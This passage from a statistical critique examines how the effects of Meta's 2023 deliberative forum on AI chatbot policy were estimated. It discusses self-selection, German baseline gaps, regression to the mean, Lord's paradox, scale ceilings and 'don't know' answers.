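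Griffin and colleagues use a formula in which the error from missing people equals the share who are missing multiplied by the difference between those present and those absent. In the American part of the 2023 forum, 59.4 percent of invitees were missing. Assuming the controls who answered represent all the volunteers, selection could produce the entire difference of −0.60 only if the people who came would have lowered their ratings by about one point more than the no-shows even without the event (0.60 divided by 0.594). Such a gap seems unlikely, especially as participants and controls started with almost the same rating, but a smaller one could account for part of the estimate.

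### The German control group

In Germany, participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of the 36 ratings before anyone had deliberated, which is far too many to be due to chance. *Baseline testing in cluster randomised controlled trials* puts the number expected by chance at one or two when researchers test 20 or more characteristics, so the American, Spanish and Brazilian counts are unremarkable.

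Testing for initial differences makes sense here because the test compares only the people who remained after most invitees and some controls dropped out. Many statisticians object to such tests on properly randomized groups, where any difference must be due to chance, but dropout can also create differences. If the assignment was random, uneven turnout is the most likely cause of the German gaps.

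Before deliberating, German participants were already more cautious than the controls about romance with chatbots, humanlike chatbots that don't identify themselves, and the use of a person's online activity. They were also more favorable to peer-reviewed science and to global authorities such as the World Health Organization. The largest gap, 1.1 points on romantic relationships, was larger than any change in the German participants' ratings between the waves. Still, Chang and colleagues call the differences small, noting that both groups leaned the same way.

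Five of Germany's eight significant results concern proposals on which participants and controls already differed before deliberation. In all five, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction to that initial difference, which regression to the mean can also produce. The largest effect concerns national organizations as a source of information. Participants' support rose by 0.48 and the controls' fell by 0.53, so more than half of the estimated effect comes from a decline among people who did not deliberate. The German figures are therefore weak evidence of the effect of deliberation.

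In Brazil, participants and controls also started with different ratings on the question about past conversations without notice, at 5.08 and 5.75. The gap then widened to 1.83 points because participants, who were already more skeptical, became much more so while the controls barely changed. This widening is easier to attribute to the event.

### What weighting can repair

YouGov weighted the participants and the controls separately so that each group matched the national population on age, gender, education and, in the United States, race. This removes differences in opinion due to these traits, but not those due to unmeasured ones, such as how willing people are to change their minds.

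The German gaps remain after weighting. The weighting was also cruder in Germany than elsewhere. The report has no German data on education beyond secondary school, so the weighting could not distinguish graduates from people whose education ended with secondary school.

Weights could be better if they used more information about people. Sanders (2012) tried this in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, which studied Europolis, a 2009 deliberative poll on immigration and climate change. Its 348 participants spent three days in Brussels, and 729 separately recruited controls answered surveys at home. The participants were more interested in politics, better educated and more often women than the controls, and they were more favorable to immigration from the start. Sanders estimated that deliberation raised support for immigration by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 10. The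 estimate was 0.41 after he weighted the participants to resemble the controls in political interest, gender and education.

The measured differences thus explained almost none of the effect. Sanders concludes that self-selection is an unconvincing explanation, or at least "not proven". Weighting cannot show whether people who spend a weekend discussing politics are more open to changing their minds than people who prefer to stay at home. The same uncertainty applies to Meta's participants. With individual answers, researchers could also weight the German controls to match the participants' first ratings, but two people who both answer 4 may still differ in how easily an argument persuades them.

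### Comparing everyone who was invited

Medical researchers avoid this problem by comparing everyone they assigned to a treatment with everyone they assigned to the control group, whether or not people received the treatment. Random assignment keeps these groups comparable, because nobody leaves a group by failing to turn up. This "intention-to-treat" analysis estimates the effect of being invited, which is smaller than the effect of attending. If deliberation lowered the ratings of American attendees by 0.60 and the invitation had no effect on the 59.4 percent of invitees who didn't attend, the average effect on all invitees would be 0.406 × −0.60, or −0.24. Dividing this average by the turnout rate of 0.406 gives the effect on those who attended.

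With this method, an effect of −0.24 would usually not be statistically significant. Even if all 968 American invitees and 389 controls had answered the second survey, the standard error would be about 0.18, again assuming that individual changes have a standard deviation of 3. The method could not be used in 2023 anyway, because the organizers sent the second survey only to the controls and to invitees who had attended.

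*Means, Motive, and Opportunity in Becoming Informed about Politics* (Esterling, Neblo and Lazer, 2011) describes a 2006 experiment in which twelve members of the US House of Representatives discussed immigration online with small groups of constituents. A week after each session, the researchers surveyed people in every group, including those who had not attended. People who had taken part did about 18 percent better on factual questions than people who had neither read the material nor attended. The researchers warned against attributing this difference to the sessions, since those who attended and answered the survey might have known more anyway.

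To deal with this, the analysis used principal stratification, which sorts people by how they would behave under each possible assignment, such as those who would attend if invited, and estimates the effect among people of the same type. The method needs assumptions because no one can observe both outcomes for one person, but it allows for unmeasured differences between those who come and those who don't. Simpler methods produced nearly the same estimates but greatly understated their uncertainty. The experiment still found that the sessions increased people's knowledge, though it leaves open whether opinions on policy would have shifted too.

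Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of deliberation in a nationwide experiment in Tanzania, reported in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*. They surveyed 2,000 adults about how the country should use revenue from newly discovered natural gas. According to the Center for Global Development, 400 of them then deliberated for two days, and the researchers polled them again along with controls who had not been invited. The registered plan, *Deliberative Democracy and Resource Rents in Tanzania*, called for choosing the invitees at random from people already in the poll, not only from those who had volunteered to deliberate.

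Support for paying out gas revenue to households in cash fell sharply among those assigned to deliberate, while the public's strong preference for spending the money over saving it stayed as strong or grew. Deliberation can therefore shift average opinions in a randomized design, although the size of a shift on gas revenue is weak evidence of how much deliberation shifts opinions about chatbots. A comparable test of the 2023 forum would have required sending the second survey to the 2,429 invitees who did not take part.

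## Regression to the mean in repeated ratings

When a participant rates a proposal 9 before deliberation and 7 after it, an argument may have persuaded them. But the 9 may also have been unusually high for that person, who would have given a lower rating the next time even without deliberation. This is regression to the mean. After an unusually high or low first measurement, the second tends to be nearer the average. Regression to the mean can make deliberation seem to moderate opinions when deliberation has had no effect. It may explain some of the German results in the 2023 forum, where participants and controls started with different ratings.

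### Why extreme ratings move inward

Suppose each person has a stable opinion t about a proposal, and each answer adds a chance error e. The error might come from a misread question, a passing mood or a guess between two neighboring numbers. The two ratings are then

first rating = t + e₁

second rating = t + e₂

The errors average zero, and the second error is unrelated to the first. Reliability, r, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences in stable opinion:

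r = variance of t / (variance of t + variance of e)

If the average rating is m, people who first answered x will on average give this rating the second time:

expected second rating = m + r(x − m)

The slope of the line that best predicts the second rating from the first is the covariance of the two ratings divided by the variance of the first. The two ratings have only t in common, so their covariance is the variance of t, and the slope is r.

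If the average rating is 5 and the reliability is 0.6, people who first answered 9 will average 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 7.4 in the second survey, and people who first answered 1 will average 2.6, even though nobody has changed their mind. More people have a stable opinion of 7 or 8 than of 10, so a 9 overstates a person's stable opinion more often than it understates it. In the second survey, the errors of those who first answered 9 average zero, so their average rating falls to their average stable opinion of 7.4.

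Regression to the mean also occurs in reverse, so people who answer 9 in the second survey will have averaged 7.4 in the first. An analyst who grouped people by their second answers would conclude that deliberation had made them more extreme, but would conclude that it had moderated them if the same people were grouped by their first answers.

The formula is less exact near 0 and 10, where the scale leaves no room for errors in one direction.

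### How reliable the ratings are

Goyal and colleagues calculated the correlation between the first rating and the change in rating, with the sign reversed, for each of 44 questions from the 2023 forum. A higher value means that high first ratings tended more strongly to fall and low ones to rise. The sign-reversed correlation would be about 0.71 if everyone answered at random both times. Among the controls, the median was 0.526.

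This figure gives an estimate of the correlation ρ between the controls' first and second ratings. If ratings are equally spread out in both waves, the measure equals √((1 − ρ)/2), which makes ρ about 0.45. Allowing for the slightly smaller spread in the second wave raises the estimate to 0.49. Controls who started four points above the average would therefore fall by about two points on average without deliberating. In Meta's 2022 forum on the metaverse, the controls' median was 0.582, which implies a lower correlation of 0.32 to 0.37.

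The correlation equals reliability only if the controls' underlying opinions did not change between the surveys. If some controls changed their minds, the reliability of a single rating is higher than the correlation. In *Decomposing Public Opinion*, Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan review the long dispute over whether such low correlations reflect unstable attitudes or poor measurement. In both cases, extreme first ratings move toward the mean.

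Individual judgments of AI answers are noisy too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which people compared chatbot answers that drew on their own stored memories with answers that did not. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The rate was 73.9 percent when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6 percent when they had first called it "slightly better", but with so few judgments, chance could explain the difference.

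The researchers then kept only the "much better" judgments to train and test their reward model. This probably removed some noise, but it also selected people's most extreme first answers. On average, the preferences behind those answers are probably weaker than the answers themselves.

People were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again, the two ratings never differed by more than one point. But one point is a quarter of the scale's range, and a similarity rating is closer to a factual judgment than a preference rating is.

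Averages over many people are far more reliable than one person's ratings. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people react to advertising in AI responses, repeatedly split the human judgments into random halves and compared the preferences estimated from each. The reliability was 0.966 for unlabeled advertising and 0.975 for labeled advertising. Likewise, if ratings in a poll have a standard deviation of 3 and a reliability of 0.5, chance errors in the answers of 393 Americans would typically move the national average by only about 0.1 points.

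### What regression distorts

Regression to the mean does not change the average of the whole sample, because the falls among people who started high balance the rises among people who started low. It therefore cannot explain the fall in the American average rating for using past conversations without notice.

Regression to the mean does not shrink the overall spread of opinion, because as some people leave the extremes, others take their places. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 3 and a reliability of 0.6. If everyone gave exactly their expected second rating, the standard deviation would fall to 1.8. But actual second ratings vary around those expected values with a standard deviation of 2.4, so the overall standard deviation is still √(1.8² + 2.4²) = 3.

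The spread of ratings shrinks if people answer more carefully the second time. In this example, stable opinion accounts for 5.4 of the total variance of 9, and error for 3.6. If more careful answers halved the error variance, the total would fall by 20 percent, to 7.2, even if nobody's opinion changed.

Something like this may have happened in the 2023 forum's control group. Goyal and colleagues found that the variance of the controls' ratings fell on 43 of 44 questions, with a median fall of 5.8 percent. The median fall among participants was 9.3 percent, so a good part of the apparent increase in agreement would probably have occurred without the event. In the 2022 forum, which was about the metaverse, the variance rose on 28 of 71 questions among participants but on only two among controls. Deliberation therefore seems to have increased disagreement on some questions.

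### Claims that deliberation moderates opinions

The evidence that deliberation moderates opinions is weakest when it comes from following people who started at the extremes. If supporters' ratings fell from 9 to 7.4 and opponents' rose from 1 to 2.6, the gap between them would shrink by 40 percent, and regression to the mean could have produced all of that change. Studies that follow people with strong initial views through a conversation with a chatbot have the same problem.

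Goyal and colleagues account for regression to the mean by comparing participants with controls. Their measure of movement toward the average was 0.564 for participants and 0.526 for controls. After accounting for changes in spread, someone who started four points above the average would fall, on average, by about 2.3 points as a participant and 2.1 points as a control. About nine tenths of the participants' movement would therefore have happened in any repeated survey.

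The remaining difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since participants had the higher figure on 38 of the 44 questions. But it does not necessarily mean that deliberation softened extreme views. Anything that lowers the correlation between the two ratings raises this measure, including people changing their minds in all directions. Participants changed places in the rankings more than controls did, which may explain the remaining difference.

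The average ratings of small discussion groups also regress to the mean. When organizers assign people to groups at random, averaging reduces the variation from chance errors and from stable opinions at the same rate, so a group's average is no more reliable than one person's rating. If the whole sample averages 5, one group starts at 7, and the reliability is 0.6, we would expect that group to average 6.2 the second time even if its members never met.

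Goyal and colleagues' data from Shaping Our Future, a 2021 event held with 38 American colleges, are consistent with regression to the mean. For each additional point in a group's average starting rating, the change in its average was 0.46 points lower, after accounting for what people said in the discussion. Regression to the mean alone would produce this result if reliability were 0.54. The event had no control group, so the data cannot show how much of the change came from the discussions.

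In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) found faint signs that small groups became more alike and more moderate. They suggest that deliberation undoes outside influences that had pushed people slightly apart. Regression to the mean could also produce some of the moderation and hide a weak tendency for groups to become more extreme.

Regression to the mean affects gaps between political parties much less, because a chance error in one rating doesn't determine which party a person belongs to. The errors largely cancel out in each party's average in both surveys. Regression is therefore a poor explanation for results like those of America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of American voters. The average ratings of Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 20 of 26 highly polarized proposals, according to Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation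 on Civic Engagement*.

Regression to the mean may have contributed to the fall in polarization on the 26 proposals, since these were the ones on which many people in the two parties held the most extreme views. If chance errors in the first survey helped some proposals onto that list, polarization on them would have fallen slightly even without deliberation. This effect should be small because there were hundreds of respondents.

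Stanford CDDRL also reports changes of up to 40 percentage points, such as when Republicans abandoned extreme positions on immigration. If that figure counts all Republicans in both surveys, regression to the mean cannot explain it, because other Republicans would have moved to the extremes by chance.

Chang and colleagues report that in the 2023 forum, chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together during deliberation. The study grouped people by chatbot use, not by their ratings, so regression should matter little on most proposals, but it matters more on those with the widest initial gaps. Only about 160 of the American participants had never used a chatbot, so with a reliability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 3, chance errors would typically shift the American gap by about 0.2 points. Splitting the controls into the same two groups would show how much the gap narrowed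 without deliberation.

### The German convergence

The table shows the five German proposals on which a significant effect of deliberation ran against a significant initial gap between participants and controls.

| German ratings: AI chatbots or their users should... | Participants | Controls | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatbots: rely mainly on the user's national organizations for information | 5.32 → 5.80 | 6.02 → 5.49 | −0.70 | +0.31 |
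| users: be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots, if informed | 3.77 → 4.31 | 4.83 → 4.76 | −1.06 | −0.45 |
| chatbots: limit conversations to friendly companionship | 8.23 → 7.94 | 7.59 → 7.73 | +0.64 | +0.21 |
| users: be free to use chatbots secretly in relationships with other people | 3.16 → 3.04 | 3.88 → 3.31 | −0.72 | −0.27 |
| chatbots: present the trade-offs on a topic from the country that created them | 5.14 → 5.65 | 5.49 → 5.49 | −0.35 | +0.16 |

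The pattern extends weakly to the other proposals. Across all 36 German ratings, the initial gap and the estimated effect have a correlation of −0.31. The estimated effect was about 0.25 points lower for each additional point by which participants started above controls.

Regression to the mean would produce a negative correlation between the initial gap and the estimated effect even if deliberation did nothing. The estimated effect is the gap after deliberation minus the gap before it, so a chance error in the first gap enters the effect with the opposite sign. If ratings have a standard deviation of 3 and a reliability of 0.5, such errors would typically shift the German gap by about 0.17 points. The initial gaps have a standard deviation of 0.44 across the 36 ratings. Errors would therefore account for about 16 percent of their variance, and the estimated effect would be about 0.16 points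 lower for each additional point of initial gap.

The observed figure of 0.25 is close to this, but its standard error is about 0.13, so it is also compatible with no relationship. That standard error is too small, because it treats the 36 ratings as independent when the same people answered many related questions. Among the 13 proposals with significant initial gaps, the gap narrowed or reversed on eight, widened on four and stayed the same on one.

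Results from the other countries give little support to regression as a general explanation. The same correlation is −0.37 in the United States, but +0.16 in Spain and +0.47 in Brazil. Chance errors should lower it in all four countries, so something else must have outweighed their effect in Spain and Brazil.

The result on national organizations, the largest estimated effect in Germany, is also too large for chance errors in the answers to explain. The initial gap of 0.70 is about four times the typical error of 0.17. If these errors were the only source of regression, it would probably account for just 0.1 points or so of the estimated effect of 1.01.

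Regression could explain more if turnout depended on people's temporary feelings when they took the first survey. Suppose a news story had briefly made some Germans distrustful of national organizations and more eager to discuss AI. Participants' first ratings would then have been unusually low for them. With a reliability of 0.5, about half of the initial gap, or 0.35 points, would have disappeared even without deliberation.

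Selective turnout would not explain all of the changes. If turnout had selected participants with unusual first answers, their ratings should have moved toward the controls' ratings, while the controls' ratings stayed roughly the same. The ratings on romantic relationships fit this pattern, but on national organizations the controls moved slightly further than the participants.

Regression also tends to close a gap rather than reverse it, yet participants ended 0.31 points above controls on national organizations, though that difference is small enough to be due to chance. A real effect could also produce convergence, if participants who started out unusually skeptical heard good arguments for the other side. The German figures are therefore consistent with regression to the mean but don't prove it. Even so, the effect on national organizations is probably somewhat overestimated, because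 chance usually inflates the largest of many uncertain estimates.

### Lord's paradox

The usual way to correct for different starting points is to adjust for the first rating. Ding and Li (2019), in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment*, show that this method and the difference in differences use the same formula with a different value of b:

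effect = (P₂ − C₂) − b(P₁ − C₁)

P and C are the average ratings of participants and controls, and the numbers indicate the wave. The difference in differences sets b to 1, which assumes that the whole initial gap would have persisted without deliberation. The adjustment method sets b to the slope that links people's second ratings to their first. Among the 2023 controls this slope was about 0.5, so the method assumes that half of the initial gap would have disappeared without deliberation.

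| German proposal | Difference in differences (b = 1) | Adjusted for first rating (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| National organizations as main source | +1.01 | +0.66 |
| Romantic relationships allowed | +0.60 | +0.08 |
| Friendly companionship only | −0.43 | −0.11 |
| Secret use in relationships with others | +0.45 | +0.09 |
| Trade-offs from chatbot's country of origin | +0.51 | +0.33 |

Three of the five effects almost disappear after the adjustment, but the estimates for past conversations without notice do not. With b at 0.5, they are about −1.5 in Brazil, −0.6 in Germany, −0.5 in Spain and −0.6 in the United States. The American and Spanish figures hardly change because participants and controls started with nearly the same rating, while the Brazilian and German effects grow. The forum's clearest finding therefore holds under both methods.

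The disagreement between the methods is called Lord's paradox, after the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who described it in 1967. In Lord's example, a university wants to know whether its dining-hall food affects male and female students differently. *Lord's Paradox and two network meta-analysis models* illustrates the problem with simulated weights. Women average 56.20 kg in September and 55.75 kg in June, while men average 70.90 kg and 70.08 kg. One statistician compares the weight changes and finds no meaningful difference between the sexes.

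A second statistician compares men and women who weighed the same in September. A weight of 63 kg is heavy for a woman and light for a man. By June, chance alone will tend to bring a woman and a man who both weighed 63 kg nearer the average for their own sex, so the man will probably be heavier. This statistician concludes that the food affects the sexes differently, even though neither sex's average weight has changed much.

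Comparing participants with controls who gave the same first rating can produce an apparent effect even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose participants have a stable average of 5.3 on some proposal and controls have one of 6.0, with a reliability of 0.5 in each group. Participants who first answered 3 will average 4.15 the second time, and controls who first answered 3 will average 4.5. Matching them therefore produces an apparent effect of −0.35.

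Van Breukelen (2026) argues in *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome* that the correct method depends on why the groups differed at the start. Adjusting for the first measurement works well if researchers assigned people to groups at random or based on that measurement. For groups that already existed, such as two towns, adjustment wrongly assumes that there was no real difference at the start. Comparing the groups' changes avoids that assumption but requires that both groups would have changed equally without the intervention.

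Van Breukelen shows how much this can matter with a Dutch trial in which some schoolchildren received letters designed to discourage smoking. Fewer children in that group smoked at the start, although the researchers had assigned schools at random. Five months later, the effect was significant when adjusting for initial smoking but not when comparing changes. After another four months, it was significant only when comparing changes.

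Methodologists still disagree about when to compare changes between groups. *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* favors comparing changes in a simulation where two groups of children differ in ability, nobody's ability changes, and the test scores contain random errors. Comparing average changes correctly shows that the groups changed equally, while adjusting for initial scores suggests that they didn't. *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* rejects comparing changes when researchers did not randomly assign people to the groups.

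The 2023 forum falls between Van Breukelen's cases. The groups did not exist before the first survey, which favors adjustment, but turnout then changed their composition. Adjustment is better if people's first ratings influenced whether they came, while difference in differences is better if lasting opinions did, because the gap between the groups would then have persisted.

Ding and Li recommend reporting both estimates. In most applications, the true effect lies between them if either method's assumption is correct. Deliberation would then have raised German participants' support for relying on national organizations by 0.66 to 1.01 points. For romantic relationships the range is 0.08 to 0.60, which is too wide to tell whether the effect mattered in practice. These ranges do not include sampling error.

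### Better measurement

Organizers could avoid much of this uncertainty by surveying people twice before deliberation. If a single rating has a reliability of r, the average of k ratings of the same proposal has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

When r is 0.5, averaging two ratings raises reliability to 0.67, and averaging three raises it to 0.75. *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (2022) finds that matching people on several earlier measurements reduces bias for this reason. Matching on a single measurement removes some differences between the groups but can also introduce regression to the mean.

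A second baseline survey also makes it possible to study people with extreme views. Analysts can use the first survey to pick out those who rated a proposal 9 or 10, then measure how their ratings changed from the second survey to the one after deliberation. Most of the regression will already have happened between the two baseline surveys. How participants and controls moved between those surveys would also show whether a gap like the German one was closing before anyone deliberated.

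This design works if the errors in the two baseline surveys are unrelated. They may be related if the surveys are only days apart, because people can remember their answers or still be in the same mood. A longer interval leaves more time for real changes of opinion. The extra survey also costs money, may make some people drop out, and gives the rest another reason to think about the subject before the event.

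Researchers can reduce measurement error without another survey by averaging several questions on the same issue. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) found in *The Strength of Issues* that this removes much of the error in American political surveys. Opinions that look unstable on single questions are much more stable when measured this way.

The method assumes that the questions measure the same underlying opinion, which is harder to justify for proposals about chatbots. Three proposals in the 2023 forum involve keeping someone uninformed: using past conversations without notice, making chatbots humanlike without telling the user, and secretly using chatbots in relationships with other people. In Brazil, the estimated effects of deliberation on all three are negative, and their average of −0.80 is a reasonable summary. The German estimates are −0.46, −0.19 and +0.45, so deliberation may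 have moved Germans' views on personal data and on relationships in opposite directions. A reader who saw only the average of −0.07 would conclude that deliberation made almost no difference to Germans' views on secrecy.

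## What the rating scale hides: ceilings, floors and "don't know" answers

Ratings can mislead even when everyone answers carefully. A participant who already rates a proposal 10 cannot show that deliberation has strengthened their support. If a participant answers "don't know", the analyst has to leave that person out or assign them a rating. Either problem can make a change between the waves look larger or smaller than it was.

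### How much a ceiling hides

Suppose opinions on a proposal follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the survey accepts only answers from 0 to 10. People whose support goes beyond 10 answer 10, which is a ceiling effect. People whose opposition goes below 0 answer 0, which is a floor effect. The survey then records this average:

recorded average = 10 × (share of people above 10) + (share between 0 and 10) × (their average opinion)

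People below 0 add nothing to the sum.

If the true average on a 0-to-10 scale is 5, about 5 percent of people have opinions beyond each end. The errors at the two ends cancel out, so the recorded average is also 5. If everyone's opinion then rises by one point, the recorded average rises by 0.90. If the true average is 8, a quarter of people are above 10 and the recorded average is only 7.55. The same one-point rise then increases the recorded average by 0.69, so almost a third of the change goes unrecorded.

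A ceiling hides falls as well, because someone whose opinion drops from 12 to 11 still answers 10. If the true average falls from 8 to 7, the recorded average falls by 0.79. The ceiling also reduces the spread of the ratings, which an analyst could easily mistake for growing agreement. When the true average rises from 8 to 9, the variance of the recorded ratings falls by 22 percent, although people disagree as much as before.

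Floors and ceilings can also distort the comparison with a control group. In the 2023 forum, German participants' average rating for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user fell from 2.76 to 2.07. The controls' average fell from 3.53 to 3.02, so the difference in differences is only −0.19. But the participants started closer to the floor, where a given change in opinion produces a smaller change in the ratings. If opinions have a standard deviation of 3, the true falls were about 0.94 points for participants and 0.61 for controls, and the estimated effect grows to about a third of a point. Whether the parallel trends assumption holds can depend on the scale used.

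In the 1994 Manchester poll on crime, most questions had five possible answers. Luskin and colleagues point out that someone who starts at 3 can move at most two points, and that many people have little reason to move at all. They conclude that an average change of one point would be about the most anyone could expect.

Luskin and colleagues do not apply this reasoning to the question with the least individual movement, which was about teaching children right from wrong to cut crime. Only 33 percent of participants changed their answer, and Luskin and colleagues attribute such stability to well-formed attitudes about family and morality. But the average was already 4.57 out of 5, so at least 57 percent of participants must have started at the top of the scale and could not have expressed stronger agreement, however much the weekend affected them.

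### Correcting for the ends of the scale

A simple correction is to divide the change by the room left on the scale before deliberation. In the 2023 forum, Americans' support for using past conversations when users are informed and can delete them rose by 0.52 from 6.98, which was 3.02 points below the top of the scale. Brazilians' support rose by 0.32 from 7.95, which was 2.05 points below the top. Both increases were about a sixth of the room available. The last column of the table shows how large the changes would be if opinions were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3.

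| Past conversations, user informed and able to delete them | Average rating | Change | Share of room used | Estimated change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 7.95 → 8.27 | +0.32 | 16% | +0.49 |
| Germany | 7.60 → 7.84 | +0.24 | 10% | +0.33 |
| Spain | 7.32 → 8.15 | +0.83 | 31% | +1.16 |
| US | 6.98 → 7.50 | +0.52 | 17% | +0.67 |

Measuring change as a share of the room left on the scale makes Brazil and the United States look almost equal, but it overcorrects for the ceiling. In the earlier example, a one-point rise in opinion equals 18 percent of the room left when the true average is 5 and 28 percent when it is 8. Near the ceiling, this measure therefore overstates a rise that the recorded change understates. The estimates in the last column suggest that the ceiling explains only part of the gap between the two countries.

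Measuring a change as a share of the room left on the scale has other flaws. A rise from 6.98 to 7.50 uses 17 percent of the room above, but a fall from 7.50 to 6.98 uses only 7 percent of the room below. When little room remains, small chance errors become large percentages. An average also hides how much room each person has. If everyone answers 8, the average is 8 and everyone can rise by two points. If 80 percent answer 10 and 20 percent answer 0, the average is still 8, but only that 20 percent can rise.

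The figures in the table do not subtract the controls' change. Brazilian controls became less favorable to this proposal, so the difference in differences is slightly larger in Brazil (0.57) than in the United States (0.51). For these two countries, subtracting the controls' change matters more than correcting for the ceiling.

The last column comes from a censored model, which treats an answer of 10 as "10 or more" and an answer of 0 as "0 or less". The model estimates the underlying average that would produce the recorded one. The estimates depend on the assumed distribution. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 3, the estimated changes are 0.57 in the United States and 0.40 in Brazil.

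It also assumes that opinions beyond "strongly support" exist and are worth measuring. This makes sense if one person who answers 10 would give up more to keep the proposal than another who also answers 10, but it makes less sense if a 10 means complete agreement.

Ordinal models go further and drop the assumption that the steps on the scale are equal. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) defines ordinal data as values that have an order and nothing more. A 9 expresses more support than an 8, but the step from 8 to 9 may be larger or smaller than the step from 5 to 6, even though averaging the ratings treats them as equal.

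Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, recommend the ordered-probit model, which places each person's opinion on a continuous line divided by thresholds. A scale from 0 to 10 has ten thresholds, and someone answers 7 if their opinion lies between the threshold separating 6 from 7 and the one separating 7 from 8. The model estimates the thresholds from the answers, so the distances between them can differ.

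Ceilings need no separate correction in an ordinal model, because the top category has no upper limit. *Ordinal Predicted Variable* explains that the model's cumulative probabilities change fastest in the middle of the distribution and slowly in its tails. The same shift in opinion therefore moves fewer people across a threshold far from the average.

The choice of model can even reverse the direction of a result. Suppose deliberation divides people more sharply, so that the true average rises from 8 to 8.3 while the standard deviation grows from 2 to 3. The recorded average falls from 7.83 to 7.77, because the new strong supporters can answer no higher than 10, while the new doubters have plenty of room to answer lower. Liddell and Kruschke warn that there is no sure way to detect such errors while treating the ratings as ordinary numbers.

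Ordered-probit models usually assume that opinions are normally distributed and that the thresholds stay the same in both waves. To fit these models, analysts also need to know how many people gave each answer. Chang and colleagues combine the answers into three groups, "oppose", "in the middle" and "favor", which are too coarse to locate the thresholds near 0 and 10.

### People who first answered 0 or 10

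Ceilings and regression to the mean both affect people who start at the top of the scale. Someone who first answers 10 can only repeat that answer or give a lower one, so any random change in their answer lowers it.

Suppose first-wave opinions, including chance errors, average 8 with a standard deviation of 3 and a reliability of 0.5. If nobody changes their mind, the people who first answered 10 will average 8.87 in the second wave. If everyone's stable opinion rises by a full point, this group will average only 9.31. An analyst who tracked only this group would conclude that deliberation had weakened their support when it had strengthened it.

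Fishkin and colleagues (2021) studied the 2019 poll America in One Room in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* They predicted that deliberation would reduce polarization even among party members who had first answered 0 or 10. These people could not give a more extreme answer on the scale, so they could only stay where they were or move toward the middle.

The table compares their second ratings with a simple prediction, based on the assumptions that they shifted with the rest of their party and that half of their initial distance from the party's average was due to chance. DACA is a program that protects some immigrants who came to the United States as children.

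| Group | First answer | Party's average | Predicted second average | Actual second average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, on admitting fewer refugees | 10 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 6.20 | 6.49 |
| Democrats, on admitting fewer refugees | 0 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Republicans, on continuing DACA | 0 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 3.79 | 3.67 |
| Democrats, on continuing DACA | 10 | 8.74 → 9.25 | 9.88 | 9.79 |

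The predictions are all within 0.3 points of the results, although they use a reliability of 0.5 from a different poll, the 2023 forum on chatbots. Republicans who most wanted fewer refugees lowered their rating by 3.5 points. Republicans as a whole lowered theirs by about 2.3 points, and regression to the mean can explain the difference. Those who most wanted fewer refugees were probably about as open to persuasion as other Republicans, which is still notable for people with such strong views.

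Fishkin and colleagues report that almost all the changes are also significant when compared with the control group's changes. People who started at an extreme are best compared with controls who first gave the same extreme answer.

Group averages also have less room to move toward the nearer end of the scale than toward the other end, as *Deliberative Distortions* acknowledges. It argues that this does not bias its finding of slight moderation, because on its scale from 0 to 1, a group can rise by 0.3 as easily as it can fall by 0.3. That is true of a group that starts at 0.6, but a group that starts at 0.8 can rise by at most 0.2. The scale may therefore account for some of the moderation, which averaged only 0.022.

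### Dropping "don't know" or scoring it at the midpoint

Chang and colleagues publish the share of Americans answering "don't know" for 27 questions, and it fell after deliberation on 26 of them. This is a plausible benefit of deliberation, since people who had never thought about a proposal formed a view. But it also means support and opposition can both rise without anyone switching sides.

Among Americans, for example, support for using past conversations when the user is informed rose from 67.2 to 74.5 percent after deliberation, but the average rating rose by only 0.09. The undecided share fell from 8.3 to 3.1 percent, the share in the middle also fell, and opposition rose slightly, from 13.0 to 14.3 percent. Among only those who gave a rating, support rose by 3.6 points instead of 7.3.

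| US support for the proposal | Percentage of everyone | Percentage of those who gave a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Past conversations, user not informed | 43.7 → 34.0 | 48.8 → 35.4 |
| Past conversations, user informed | 67.2 → 74.5 | 73.3 → 76.9 |
| Past conversations, user informed and able to delete them | 67.3 → 78.0 | 75.3 → 80.0 |
| Chatbots with an entertaining personality should stay in that role | 42.7 → 58.3 | 55.8 → 66.9 |

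Counting or excluding "don't know" answers affects which proposals have a majority. On entertaining chatbots, the majority that seemed to emerge during deliberation already existed beforehand among people who had an opinion. Chang and colleagues write that after deliberation, only Spain had a majority for letting chatbots meant to entertain favor unpredictable and edgy responses. Without the "don't know" answers, all four countries had a majority, ranging from 50.4 percent in Germany to 57.8 percent in Spain.

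Percentages and averages can also move in opposite directions. On whether chatbots should be humanlike at all, the share of Americans in favor rose from 39.4 to 43.4 percent, while the average fell from just above the midpoint to just below it. A percentage counts a 6 and a 10 as equal support, so it misses changes in strength. Averages reflect strength, but they can stay almost the same when support and opposition both grow. In Germany, support for keeping entertaining chatbots in their role rose by 7.7 points and opposition by 7.0, as "don't know" answers fell by 10.0, but the average only moved from 5.66 to 5.62.

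To calculate an average rating, analysts have to decide how to handle people who answered "don't know". Dropping them avoids inventing opinions for them, but then the averages before and after deliberation describe different groups. Analysts can avoid this by including only people who gave ratings in both waves, though that excludes participants who formed an opinion during the event.

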